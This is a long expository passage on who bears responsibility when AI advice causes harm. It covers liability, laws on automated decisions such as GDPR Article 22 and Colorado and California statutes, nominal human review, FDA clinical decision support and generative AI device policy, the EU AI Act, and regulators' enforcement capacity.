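In October 2026, groups representing American healthcare providers asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices built on generative AI. The groups argue that the makers are best equipped to evaluate these tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Developers usually answer that they supply a tool and the clinic controls how people use it. The FDA does not award compensation, but the duties it sets can influence what courts expect of each side.

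The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which is a useful test for deciding who should pay when advice causes harm.

Suppose 500 hospitals use a sepsis model that scores patients too low after surgery. The vendor could correct it once for £1 million, equivalent to £2,000 per hospital. If each hospital instead paid doctors £80 an hour to spend three extra minutes on each of 1,000 surgical patients a year, the checks would cost £4,000 per hospital and £2 million in total every year. If the doctors caught 30% of the errors, they would still miss most of them. The providers are therefore right that the vendor should be liable for a fault like this one.

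The case for making designers pay is weaker when the fault arises where the system is used. The right alert threshold varies between hospitals, as it did for Epic's second sepsis model, and a designer cannot set it well without the hospital's data and cooperation. The designer also cannot add a second doctor to a ward where one looks after forty patients. The hospital can do both, and it should bear the loss if it doesn't. An insurer that tells staff to stay within 1% of a projection should also bear the loss, because it could prevent the harm by dropping the target.

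Developers who make this argument also overlook how much they influence the use of their systems from a distance. A vendor that leaves the uncertainty range off the screen, or makes "accept" the easiest button to press, can fix that design for every customer in one update. If tests show that most doctors accept wrong advice, the designer can no longer treat that behaviour as unexpected.

Reviewers can easily prevent only a few kinds of harm. The doctor at the bedside is often the only person who could notice that a blood test belongs to someone else or that a patient looks much worse than the score suggests. Failing to act on such a sign may well be negligent. But making doctors pay for every wrong recommendation they accept would require them to find errors that most of them cannot see. The jury experiments also suggest that rejecting more advice would not make doctors safer from liability.

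The EU's approach comes close to this division for physical injuries, since the patient can collect from the designer and the companies can then argue about their shares. But while the directive stops a vendor from limiting its liability to the patient, it does not clearly stop the vendor from requiring the hospital to reimburse it under a contract. A hospital that signs such a contract may pay for faults that only the vendor could have fixed, and the vendor would have less reason to fix them.

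## Legal tests of how far a system influenced a decision

A court that awards damages has to work out what a doctor or recruiter would have decided without the software. Many laws on automated decisions depend on a similar judgement, because they apply only if the software influenced the decision strongly enough. Below that threshold, a company may not have to notify the affected person, explain the decision or review it.

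Suppose a tool ranks 200 job applicants. A recruiter reads the top 20 applications and hires one of those people, and nobody opens the other 180. Seven laws set different thresholds for cases like this:

| Law | Operative words | Applies from | The 180 unread applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | "solely" automated | 25 May 2018; extended by the SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 | Probably covered |
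| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | "no meaningful human involvement" | 5 February 2026 | Probably covered |
| Australia's Privacy Act | "substantially and directly related" to a decision | 10 December 2026 | Probably covered, but only by a duty to publish general information |
| California's privacy rules | "substantially replace" human decisions | 1 January 2027 | Probably covered, if the employer is large enough |
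| Colorado's SB 26-189 | "materially influence" | 1 January 2027 | Covered |
| California's SB 947 | "rely solely" or "primarily" | 1 July 2027 | Not covered, because the law concerns discipline and dismissal |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | exempt if "not materially influencing" the outcome | 2 December 2027 | Covered |

### When software decides alone

The GDPR bans software from making decisions on its own that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that uses the contract or consent exception must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

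The software seems to have rejected the 180 applicants whose applications the recruiter didn't read, because nobody considered them individually. The employer could argue that the recruiter decided about all 200 by choosing to stop at 20. But the recruiter would have stopped there whoever was ranked 57th, and only the software's ranking put this applicant in that place. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 20 whose applications the recruiter read.

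The employer might also argue that the cut-off is a simple rule that a person set in advance. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), addresses this argument in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A shop that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, even though software applies it. But a lettings platform leaves the decision to its software when that software assesses would-be tenants from their payment behaviour and past landlords' ratings. Ranking CVs is much closer to assessing tenants.

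Article 22 would be easy to avoid if it covered only the last step in a decision. A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, it described its method in broad terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

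In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the banks drew strongly on the score, it played a "determining role", and Article 22 applied to the agency that produced it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the law, because the agency that understood the score would not have owed the loan applicant, OQ, an explanation, and a bank that did would generally not have had the information to give one.

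The ruling makes a designer's legal position depend on what its customers do. A score may fall outside Article 22 while lenders treat it as one factor among ten, but come under it once they start refusing everyone below a certain number. A recruitment agency that sends candidates' scores to employers could be in SCHUFA's position if those employers rarely interview anyone with a low score. The court set no percentage, so a designer can't tell exactly how often customers must follow a score before Article 22 applies. "Almost all" also describes only how often the banks' decisions matched the score, and some banks might have refused the same people without seeing one.

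UK law still distinguishes solely automated decisions but has relaxed the ban on them. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rested on profiling, meaning the use of software to evaluate personal traits. The government can also issue regulations specifying which kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

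*Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An employer can generally let software reject applicant 57 unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. But the employer must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention.

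The same Act contains a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Under that test, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer has that opportunity in 1,000 decisions and never uses it, all 1,000 still fall outside the definition.

California's privacy rules cover a system only if a business uses its output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* gives the definition, under which a human reviewer must:

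- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The recruiter may meet all three conditions for the 20 applications but fails the second for the other 180. Even so, these rules would do little for many applicants. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, they apply only to businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data. A covered business must normally let people opt out of the system or appeal to a human, but not in hiring if the tool only assesses ability to do the job and does not unlawfully discriminate.

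### When advice is enough

The EU's AI Act makes the opposite presumption. It lists recruitment tools that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and a designer has to show that its tool deserves an exemption under Article 6(3). A tool that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify because it does not materially influence who gets the job. A system that profiles people cannot qualify, and a tool that ranks applicants by their personal data almost certainly profiles them. Its designer would therefore have the same duties even if the recruiter read all 200 applications carefully.

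Australia's threshold is also low, but the consequences of meeting it are mild. An organisation must explain in its privacy policy what kinds of significant decisions its software makes, or helps to make by doing something "substantially and directly related" to them. Applicant 57 would have to read the policy to learn about the tool, and would gain no right to challenge the result. Most businesses with an annual turnover of A$3 million or less are exempt.

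The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. An employer that uses such software must tell a rejected applicant within 30 days what part it played. The applicant can correct wrong data, though not a score or an opinion, and can ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer will probably argue that rereading 180 applications is not commercially reasonable.

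The Colorado law largely exempts fraud prevention, marketing, healthcare providers subject to federal privacy law and medical devices overseen by federal regulators, so most sepsis alerts would fall outside it. It also exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a person to review, provided they don't produce a score, ranking or similar inference that materially influences the decision. This could exempt some influential software. If a tool summarises 200 CVs and omits one applicant's best job, the recruiter may reject that person because of the omission, even though the tool produced no score.

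Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix the problem. In discrimination cases, the law also generally voids contract terms that require an employer to pay for the vendor's own violations, or the vendor to pay for the employer's.

California's SB 947 protects people who already have a job, so it would not help any of the 200 applicants. An employer may not rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss someone, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). If the employer relies primarily on software, it must have a person corroborate the output. It must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. The law does not apply to workers whose union agreement explicitly waives it and gives them other protection against management by algorithm.

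### The reward for a nominal reviewer

By October 2026 the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber €824,990,000. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber.

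The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practice but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final judgment.

If a clerk had approved each block, the case would have depended on whether the clerk's involvement was meaningful. This gives other companies a reason to employ such a clerk. The employer with 200 applicants would need 15 hours to read the remaining 180 applications at five minutes each, but only 15 minutes to click "confirm rejection" at five seconds each. The clicking would not help the applicants, but they would lose their rights under Article 22 if a regulator accepted it as human involvement.

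Ogletree Deakins, an American law firm that represents employers, already tells businesses that they can avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities" with enough human involvement. The firm does explain that reviewers need training and must actively analyse the output, so it isn't recommending a sham review. But a company that wants to save money will look for the least involvement that satisfies a regulator.

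LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local-government technology office and a law firm, points out that human review has two functions in this area of law. It determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and the law may also require a company to provide it. A company could therefore use the same weak review both to keep a decision outside the rules and to answer a complaint when the rules do apply.

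A theoretical power to override a system proves very little about human involvement in a decision. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US labour board that its system generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), Amazon denied that software dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override it. The company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year at one Baltimore warehouse, which employed about 2,500. The number of times supervisors stopped a dismissal would be better evidence of how much they were involved than their power to do so.

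The incentive is weaker where the threshold is low. A recruiter who clicks through 180 rejections does not make the ranking a trivial factor under Colorado's law or make a profiling tool exempt under the AI Act. But a low threshold also covers software that barely affects decisions, so companies have to send notices that few people need.

Trade groups have asked Colorado to narrow its test for this reason. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, wants a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the law if a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if they consult the output. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wants the state to define "materially influence" through a human-involvement standard. Either change could create the same incentive in Colorado as in California, unless the rules also required proof that the person had used their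 authority.

### What counts as real involvement

European regulators' 2017 guidelines required human involvement to be more than "a token review", as Rijo recounts. Newer definitions are more specific. Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer must have the training to understand the system's logic and limits, the authority to change the result, and the relevant data. They must also step in before the decision affects anyone. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. Colorado's definition of meaningful human review requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

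These definitions would exclude a clerk who has no power to refuse. Because neither regulators nor legislators have set a minimum time per case, the definitions are less effective at excluding a qualified manager who has full authority but no time. The bail judges who overrode an algorithm also showed that competence and authority do not guarantee good decisions.

A more specific weakness of SB 947 is that the person who corroborates the software's output may use the same data that produced it. Suppose a faulty scanner records 90 idle minutes for a warehouse worker, and the worker's productivity score falls. A supervisor who checks the score against the scanner's log will find the same 90 minutes and confirm the result. The bill allows the supervisor to interview the worker's colleagues instead, but does not require it.

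Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. In *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026), the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who introduced the bill, promised "independent verification". A version described in the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* required an independent investigation. Neither requirement is in the final law. The ICO's draft has a similar problem, because it counts a manager's decision to issue a lateness warning as meaningful when the manager has reviewed data from the same clocking-in system that flagged the employee.

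In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". It said reviewers should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the software's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that they need permission and practical power to act in the time available. The committee's report is a recommendation to the government and does not change the law. The independence it recommends would also be hard to achieve where reviewers see the software's score before the case file, as they do in many systems.

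An older rule of English public law applies whether or not data protection law treats a decision as automated. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had tried to force a council to carry out plans for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock said that a public decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to learn the relevant facts. A benefits officer who stops a payment because of a fraud score, without opening the claimant's file, may breach this duty. A nominal reviewer makes the agency's position worse under this rule, because the failure to inquire is itself unlawful.

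*Tameside* has limits too. It binds public bodies, so it would not help applicants to a private company. The decision-maker chooses how much to investigate, and a court will usually intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A claimant must bring a case promptly, normally within three months, and may not know by then that the agency used a score.

### Evidence that a person decided

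Applicants see none of the employer's records, so it matters who has to prove that a person was involved. In proceedings over SB 947's main duties, once someone shows that an employer used software in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. This is probably the law's best feature. The basic penalty is small, at $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 300 people would owe $150,000. Workers also can't bring the case themselves.

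Colorado may also put the burden on companies. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two alternative definitions of a factor too minor to count, ahead of a hearing set for 26 October. One covers only influence that was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". The other covers any output that was not "a substantial factor", for instance because other information mattered much more. Both would presume that a ranking influenced a decision if the outcome matched the ranking and either the decision-maker saw it or the employer used it to screen applications.

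The two proposals differ in how an employer could rebut the presumption. Under the "trivial" version, the employer could show that the recruiter recorded a judgement before seeing the ranking, never looked at the ranking, or decided against it. Under the "substantial factor" version, the employer could show that a knowledgeable person with authority reviewed other important information, and that the outcome was consistent with that information. The "trivial" version seems better because a time-stamped judgement is hard to invent afterwards, whereas most applications contain something consistent with rejection.

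The sepsis hospital's figures show how much the choice of evidence matters, though Colorado's law would probably not apply there. Doctors accepted 925 recommendations. They had already reached the same view in 850 of those cases and changed their minds in the other 75. A test based on agreement would count all 925 decisions as influenced, while a test based on recorded first judgements would count only 75. The second count may be too low, since a doctor whose first guess matches the software may stop looking for other explanations.

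Activity logs are better at disproving involvement than proving it. If nobody opened a job application, no person assessed it, but someone who had it open for four minutes may not have read it. An employer can learn more by giving two recruiters the same applications with different scores attached. If their choices follow the scores regardless of what the applications contain, the recruiters are adding very little to the decision.

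The employer could also pick 20 of the 180 unread applications at random and mix them with the top 20, without showing the ranks. Suppose the recruiter marks three of the 20 random applications as worth interviewing. That suggests about 27 of the 180 applicants were worth interviewing, although with so small a sample the true number could be anywhere from about 6 to 68. This would help the employer decide how far down the list to read. Under the ICO's draft, though, it would not make the other 160 rejections human decisions, because nobody would have read those applications.

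## Regulatory review: approval, monitoring and enforcement

A regulator can demand test results that an organization might otherwise keep to itself, such as an employer's embarrassing findings about its own ranking tool. For some products, it can also forbid sales until the designer supplies evidence. It can act before anyone uses the system, while people are using it, or after someone is harmed.

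| When | What a regulator can do | What it can find out | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Require tests, refuse permission | Average accuracy, gaps in the test data, poor instructions | Rare faults, local conditions, habits that users form later |
| During use | Require reports, inspect records, order changes | Drift, the effects of updates, how often people follow the advice | Errors that nobody notices or reports |
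| After harm | Investigate, fine, order a withdrawal | What happened in a particular case, if the records survive | Harm that nobody traced to the software |

Suppose a sepsis model has a fault that harms one patient in 10,000. A study of 2,000 patients has about an 82% chance of including no such case. Once 500 hospitals each use the model on 10,000 patients a year, the fault harms about 500 patients a year. If staff recognise and report one case in 50, the regulator gets ten reports a year, which may be enough to start an investigation.

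Over-reliance is much easier to find early because it is common. If doctors accept 70% of wrong recommendations, a study that gave doctors 100 wrong recommendations would reveal the problem before the product went on sale. People may rely on a system more as they get used to it, so the regulator would have to check again later.

### The four criteria in American law

The FDA can review medical software before use only if the software counts as a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision support out of that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption, which applies to software that meets all four of these criteria:

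1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a device that takes readings from the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
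4. It enables that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device, but it doesn't always need a clinical trial. Many designers need only show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

The fourth criterion makes the exemption depend on reliance. In its guidance, transcribed in full by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA advises designers to state who the software is for, what data it uses, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

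One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its designer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the doctor has enough time to think. The software still counts as a device, because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the patient's record, whether the test cases were independent of the training cases, or which factors most influenced the advice.

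This standard demands a lot of documentation but barely covers how doctors use the software. Designers have to make independent review possible, and the FDA mentions that some may need usability tests, but it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that doctors must catch. Designers also first decide for themselves whether their software is exempt, so the FDA may never look at a product that was wrongly treated as exempt.

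### What the January 2026 guidance changed

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software failed the third criterion if it gave a doctor a single recommendation instead of a list. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that this seemed to force designers to offer several options even when only one made clinical sense.

Under the new guidance, software that gives a specific directive still fails the criterion. But the FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics, but the FDA will regulate it if it also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection.

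Covington notes that the guidance doesn't explain how to decide when only one option is appropriate. This gap is serious because a designer has to be confident of the right answer before dropping the alternatives, and doctors most need alternatives when the answer is doubtful. But listing several options is not always safer, as Spitzer and colleagues found with radiologists.

The tolerance is also easy to reverse. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the FDA can withdraw it because the software remains legally a device. They find it unusual that the agency made such large changes without asking for public comment.

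Law firms disagree about how the new guidance treats urgent decisions. The 2022 version discussed time pressure and automation bias under the third criterion, and the new version removes that discussion. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) concludes that the FDA has widened the exemption by softening its position on both factors. Covington thinks the FDA moved time pressure to the fourth criterion and kept its overall approach, while Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the analysis as spread across both criteria.

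The FDA's text contradicts Sheppard Mullin. It states under the fourth criterion that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision does not qualify, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis of the advice. It also discusses automation bias under that criterion. Software has to meet all four criteria, so failing the fourth disqualifies it just as failing the third would.

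The FDA's own editing caused some of the confusion. The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) noted that at least one reference to urgent decisions remained under the third criterion, perhaps by oversight. On 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance to delete such a reference, but many of its examples still list urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4".

One of those examples is software that detects sepsis and alerts a clinician, so the hospital's alert is a device. The tolerance for single recommendations doesn't cover urgent tools either. The FDA will leave alone a score that predicts future heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but not one that predicts it for the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that designers don't know how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must reach before the FDA would leave it alone.

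The FDA's reasoning is clearer with time pressure under the fourth criterion, because urgency now matters for how it affects reliance. Cooley notes that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one paper, from 2004, and the countdown in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment had mixed effects on that bias. But the FDA doesn't need to prove that time pressure worsens the bias, since a doctor who has no time to read an explanation can't review it.

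### Why advice to patients is a device

The statute's third criterion mentions only health care professionals, so software that gives medical recommendations to patients or their carers remains a device. The FDA's example is a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. This limit also has a practical basis, because the exemption depends on a trained person being able to check the advice, and most patients don't have that training. Under separate policies, the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software.

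### The international matrix

The American criteria sort software into two categories. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a framework that instead grades medical software by the seriousness of the patient's condition and the role of the information the software provides. The FDA's guidance refers designers to this framework.

| Patient's condition | Information used to treat or diagnose | Information that drives clinical management | Information that informs clinical management |
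|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest effect on patients and category I the least. Information "informs" when it gives a clinician options or background, and "drives" when it guides the next test or treatment. Somebody acts immediately or soon on information in the left-hand column. A list of treatments for mild acne belongs in category I. A sepsis alert concerns a critical condition, so it belongs in category III if it guides the doctor's next step and in category IV if doctors treat patients based on it.

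The matrix depends on how the designer describes the software. A vendor could claim that its sepsis alert only informs doctors, which would put it in category II. At the hypothetical hospital, doctors deferred to the software in half of the cases where they disagreed with it, which suggests that it does more than inform them. A regulator could use such a figure to challenge the vendor's description, but the matrix doesn't require anyone to collect it.

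The forum also produced a companion document on the clinical evidence that software needs. The FDA withdrew its own version on 7 January 2026, according to Sheppard Mullin, although the decision-support guidance still lists it among existing policies.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

On 18 August 2026 the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with its own grid. In it, the agency seeks advice, changes no policy, and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers.

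One side of the grid measures how independently the software acts, from providing general information, through giving advice that directs someone's actions, to acting under a clinician's supervision or alone. The other side measures the harm from relying on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high.

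The FDA would not rely on labels, so adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The agency would also assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a system can start with general information and end by telling someone what to do. A system that told everyone to go to hospital would also count as a failure.

For approval, the FDA is considering a process modelled on how doctors qualify. Designers would first test the finished product without patients, on skills such as recognising emergencies and admitting uncertainty. They would then confirm the results in one or more of these ways:

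- running the software on past patients' data
- "shadow deployment", in which the software runs in a working clinic but its output has no effect on care
- conversations with actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- a prospective study, which follows patients from the start and may be a randomised trial

Most of these methods provide little evidence about over-reliance. In shadow deployment, the designer hides the output from the people providing care, so they cannot defer to it. A prospective study could show how doctors respond to wrong advice, but the FDA suggests that not every device would need one. The proposed tests do cover automation bias, as part of assessing how well software communicates. A test without users can detect wording that might encourage the bias, but it can't measure how often the bias affects people's decisions.

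The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that open-ended, changing systems are difficult to evaluate fully in advance. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having clinicians review samples of output, and checking for drift.

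Innolitics, which helps companies get their products approved, strongly favours this exchange. It argues that a study before approval captures only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. The first point is a good one for software that changes every few months. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more cautious, noting that the FDA has offered a similar exchange before but been reluctant to follow through. Lenz adds that the monitoring might require new legal powers. If the FDA relaxed its demands before it had those powers, companies would get quicker approval, but the monitoring meant to protect patients might not happen.

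A device may also depend on another company's language model, which that company can update without the device maker's agreement. The FDA suggests that model makers could file confidential details about their training data, known failures and update plans, for device makers to refer to in their applications. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model makers have little incentive to disclose much.

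The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI* by RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists. Vaidya reported that healthcare providers want developers to bear responsibility. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the grid in principle but wants objective criteria for placing a product on it. It warns that sharp boundaries would lead companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

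The Chamber also objects to treating a tool as riskier just because patients use it. It compares software that gathers information for a future appointment with software that tells someone to change their medication now. The difference in risk is real, but it depends on a clinician seeing the output before the patient acts. A designer that relies on this argument should have to show that a clinician normally sees the output first.

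### The cost of delay and the value of a doctor's check

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, was among those who worried that the 2022 guidance would lead developers to limit what their products can do in order to avoid costly regulation, according to the National Law Review. If they do, patients lose the benefit of the missing features, and accident reports don't record that loss.

Suppose review delays ten tools by a year. Nine of them would each prevent 100 deaths a year, so the delay leads to 900 deaths. The tenth would cause *X* deaths a year until someone withdrew it, but review would block it. If withdrawing it would otherwise take three years, review saves lives overall only if *X* is more than 300. If monitoring would get the tool withdrawn within six months, *X* would have to be more than 1,800.

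Good monitoring after release weakens the case for a long review beforehand. But hospitals had used Epic's first sepsis model for about three years before Wong and colleagues published their outside test, and many kept using it afterwards. Companies that want lighter review should have to explain why faults in their systems would be found sooner.

The strongest objection to the exemption is that it relies on doctors to check the advice, which they often do badly. Wrong advice apparently misled even the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, who had more than 12 minutes per case. Explanations made no clear difference in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. An exempt product could therefore meet all four criteria and still mislead many of its users.

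These experiments can't show how many patients are harmed by exempt software. Ending the exemption would also send vaccination reminders and drug-interaction warnings through device review, which would take a lot of officials' time and probably achieve little.

It would be better to keep the exemption for low-risk software but, where missing a software error could do serious harm, require designers to test whether doctors catch such errors. Suppose 80 doctors, half of them using the software, each judge 25 cases. At five minutes a case and $150 an hour, their time would cost $25,000, and preparing good cases would add to that. If a fifth of the software's recommendations were wrong, the doctors using it would see about 200 wrong recommendations, enough for a rough estimate of how many they catch.

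### How the EU's AI Act differs

The AI Act covers hiring, credit, welfare and other fields where the United States has no equivalent of the FDA. Designers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, write technical documentation, enable logging, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and make their systems accurate and secure, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026).

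Under Article 43, most designers assess their own products. The maker of a CV-ranking tool, for example, checks it against these requirements and declares that it complies, without an outside assessor. Some biometric systems need outside assessment, as do many AI medical devices under the EU's separate device rules. A European vendor of recruitment software can therefore sell its product without an official's approval, which an American vendor of sepsis software may need.

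The designer must also register most listed systems in an EU database, and public authorities must register their use of them. Regulators can then see that a system exists and who makes it, which New York City never knew about the hiring tools its employers used. They can't tell from registration whether the designer's self-assessment was any good.

Deployers must arrange human oversight, follow the system's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to create a serious risk. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them. For most listed systems, Article 86 lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output ask the deployer to explain the system's role. This right applies even if a person made the final decision, so it could help people who fall outside the data protection rules on solely automated decisions.

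Some deployers must also assess how a system is likely to affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or price their life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants does not have to do this assessment. A welfare agency would have to describe who the system might harm, how staff will oversee it, and what the agency will do if something goes wrong, but it would not have to measure whether staff catch the system's mistakes.

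Designers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning about them. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts even if the system caused the harm only indirectly, which matters for software that influences a person's decision. But designers can't report incidents they don't know about, and they are unlikely to learn that a biased ranking kept a good candidate from getting a job. Designers of medical devices generally report injuries through the system that device law already provides.

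A designer that builds on another company's language model may not have enough information to assess itself properly. Punzi and colleagues describe a recruitment system in which such a model reads CVs, scores applicants and helps produce a shortlist. The recruitment vendor is responsible for complying with the high-risk rules, but the model's maker may hold technical details that the vendor needs as evidence. The employer may then struggle to oversee a system that its vendor doesn't fully understand.

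None of this is in full effect yet. The amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Guides that give August 2026 as the start date are outdated.

### Can regulators enforce the rules?

If a national authority has 20 investigators who can each finish six cases a year, and 6,000 employers use ranking tools, each employer faces a 2% chance of investigation in any year. If complying costs €200,000 a year, an employer that cared only about money would comply only if it expected an investigation to lead to a fine of more than €10 million. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of most high-risk duties, but few authorities are likely to impose €10 million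 for a first offence. Authorities would do better to choose cases well, using complaints and incident reports, than to rely on the size of the fine.

Investigators also need the skill to recognise a violation. New York City's department missed most of the potential problems that the State Comptroller later found in employers' hiring audits. The AI Act gives authorities access to a designer's documentation and, where necessary, its training data and source code, but the deployer's records of what people did with the advice are usually the most useful evidence of reliance.

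An attorney quoted by MedTech Dive expects the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to rely heavily on companies for updates about generative AI devices. A commenter in RAPS's *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* noted that the agency's draft guidance on AI devices encouraged monitoring after sale but did not require it. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, opposes duplicative or prescriptive monitoring rules, according to Healthcare Dive. It has a point about duplication, but a company that chooses its own measures can leave out unfavorable ones.

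Enforcement is slow even when a regulator has plenty of evidence. The Dutch fine against Uber concerned events that ended in 2022, and the company's appeal is still open. A designer may replace its model several times before such a case ends. An authority that can order changes early will often protect more people than one that can only impose a large fine later.

European data protection authorities plan a joint action on recruitment in 2027, which will test how well they can investigate many employers at once. Their earlier joint actions combined questionnaires with formal investigations. In this one, they will have to rely mainly on data protection law, because the AI Act's duties for recruitment tools don't start until December 2027.

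Questionnaires alone would probably reveal little about ranking tools. Most of the New York employers that answered Wright and colleagues said the law did not apply to them. The European authorities can demand records as well as answers. They could ask an employer for the rankings from one recent vacancy and a log of which applications its recruiters opened, to find out how many applicants its recruiters never assessed.

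## Advice given directly to the public

Most of the systems described so far advise someone whose job is to decide about other people. But a person who asks a chatbot whether a headache needs a doctor is both the reviewer and the affected person. Nobody has trained them to recognise a wrong answer, no employer tells them when to ask for help, and no colleague rechecks their decisions. If things go badly, they may already have deleted the conversation. Even a saved copy would probably not include the version of the model or the company's hidden instructions to it.

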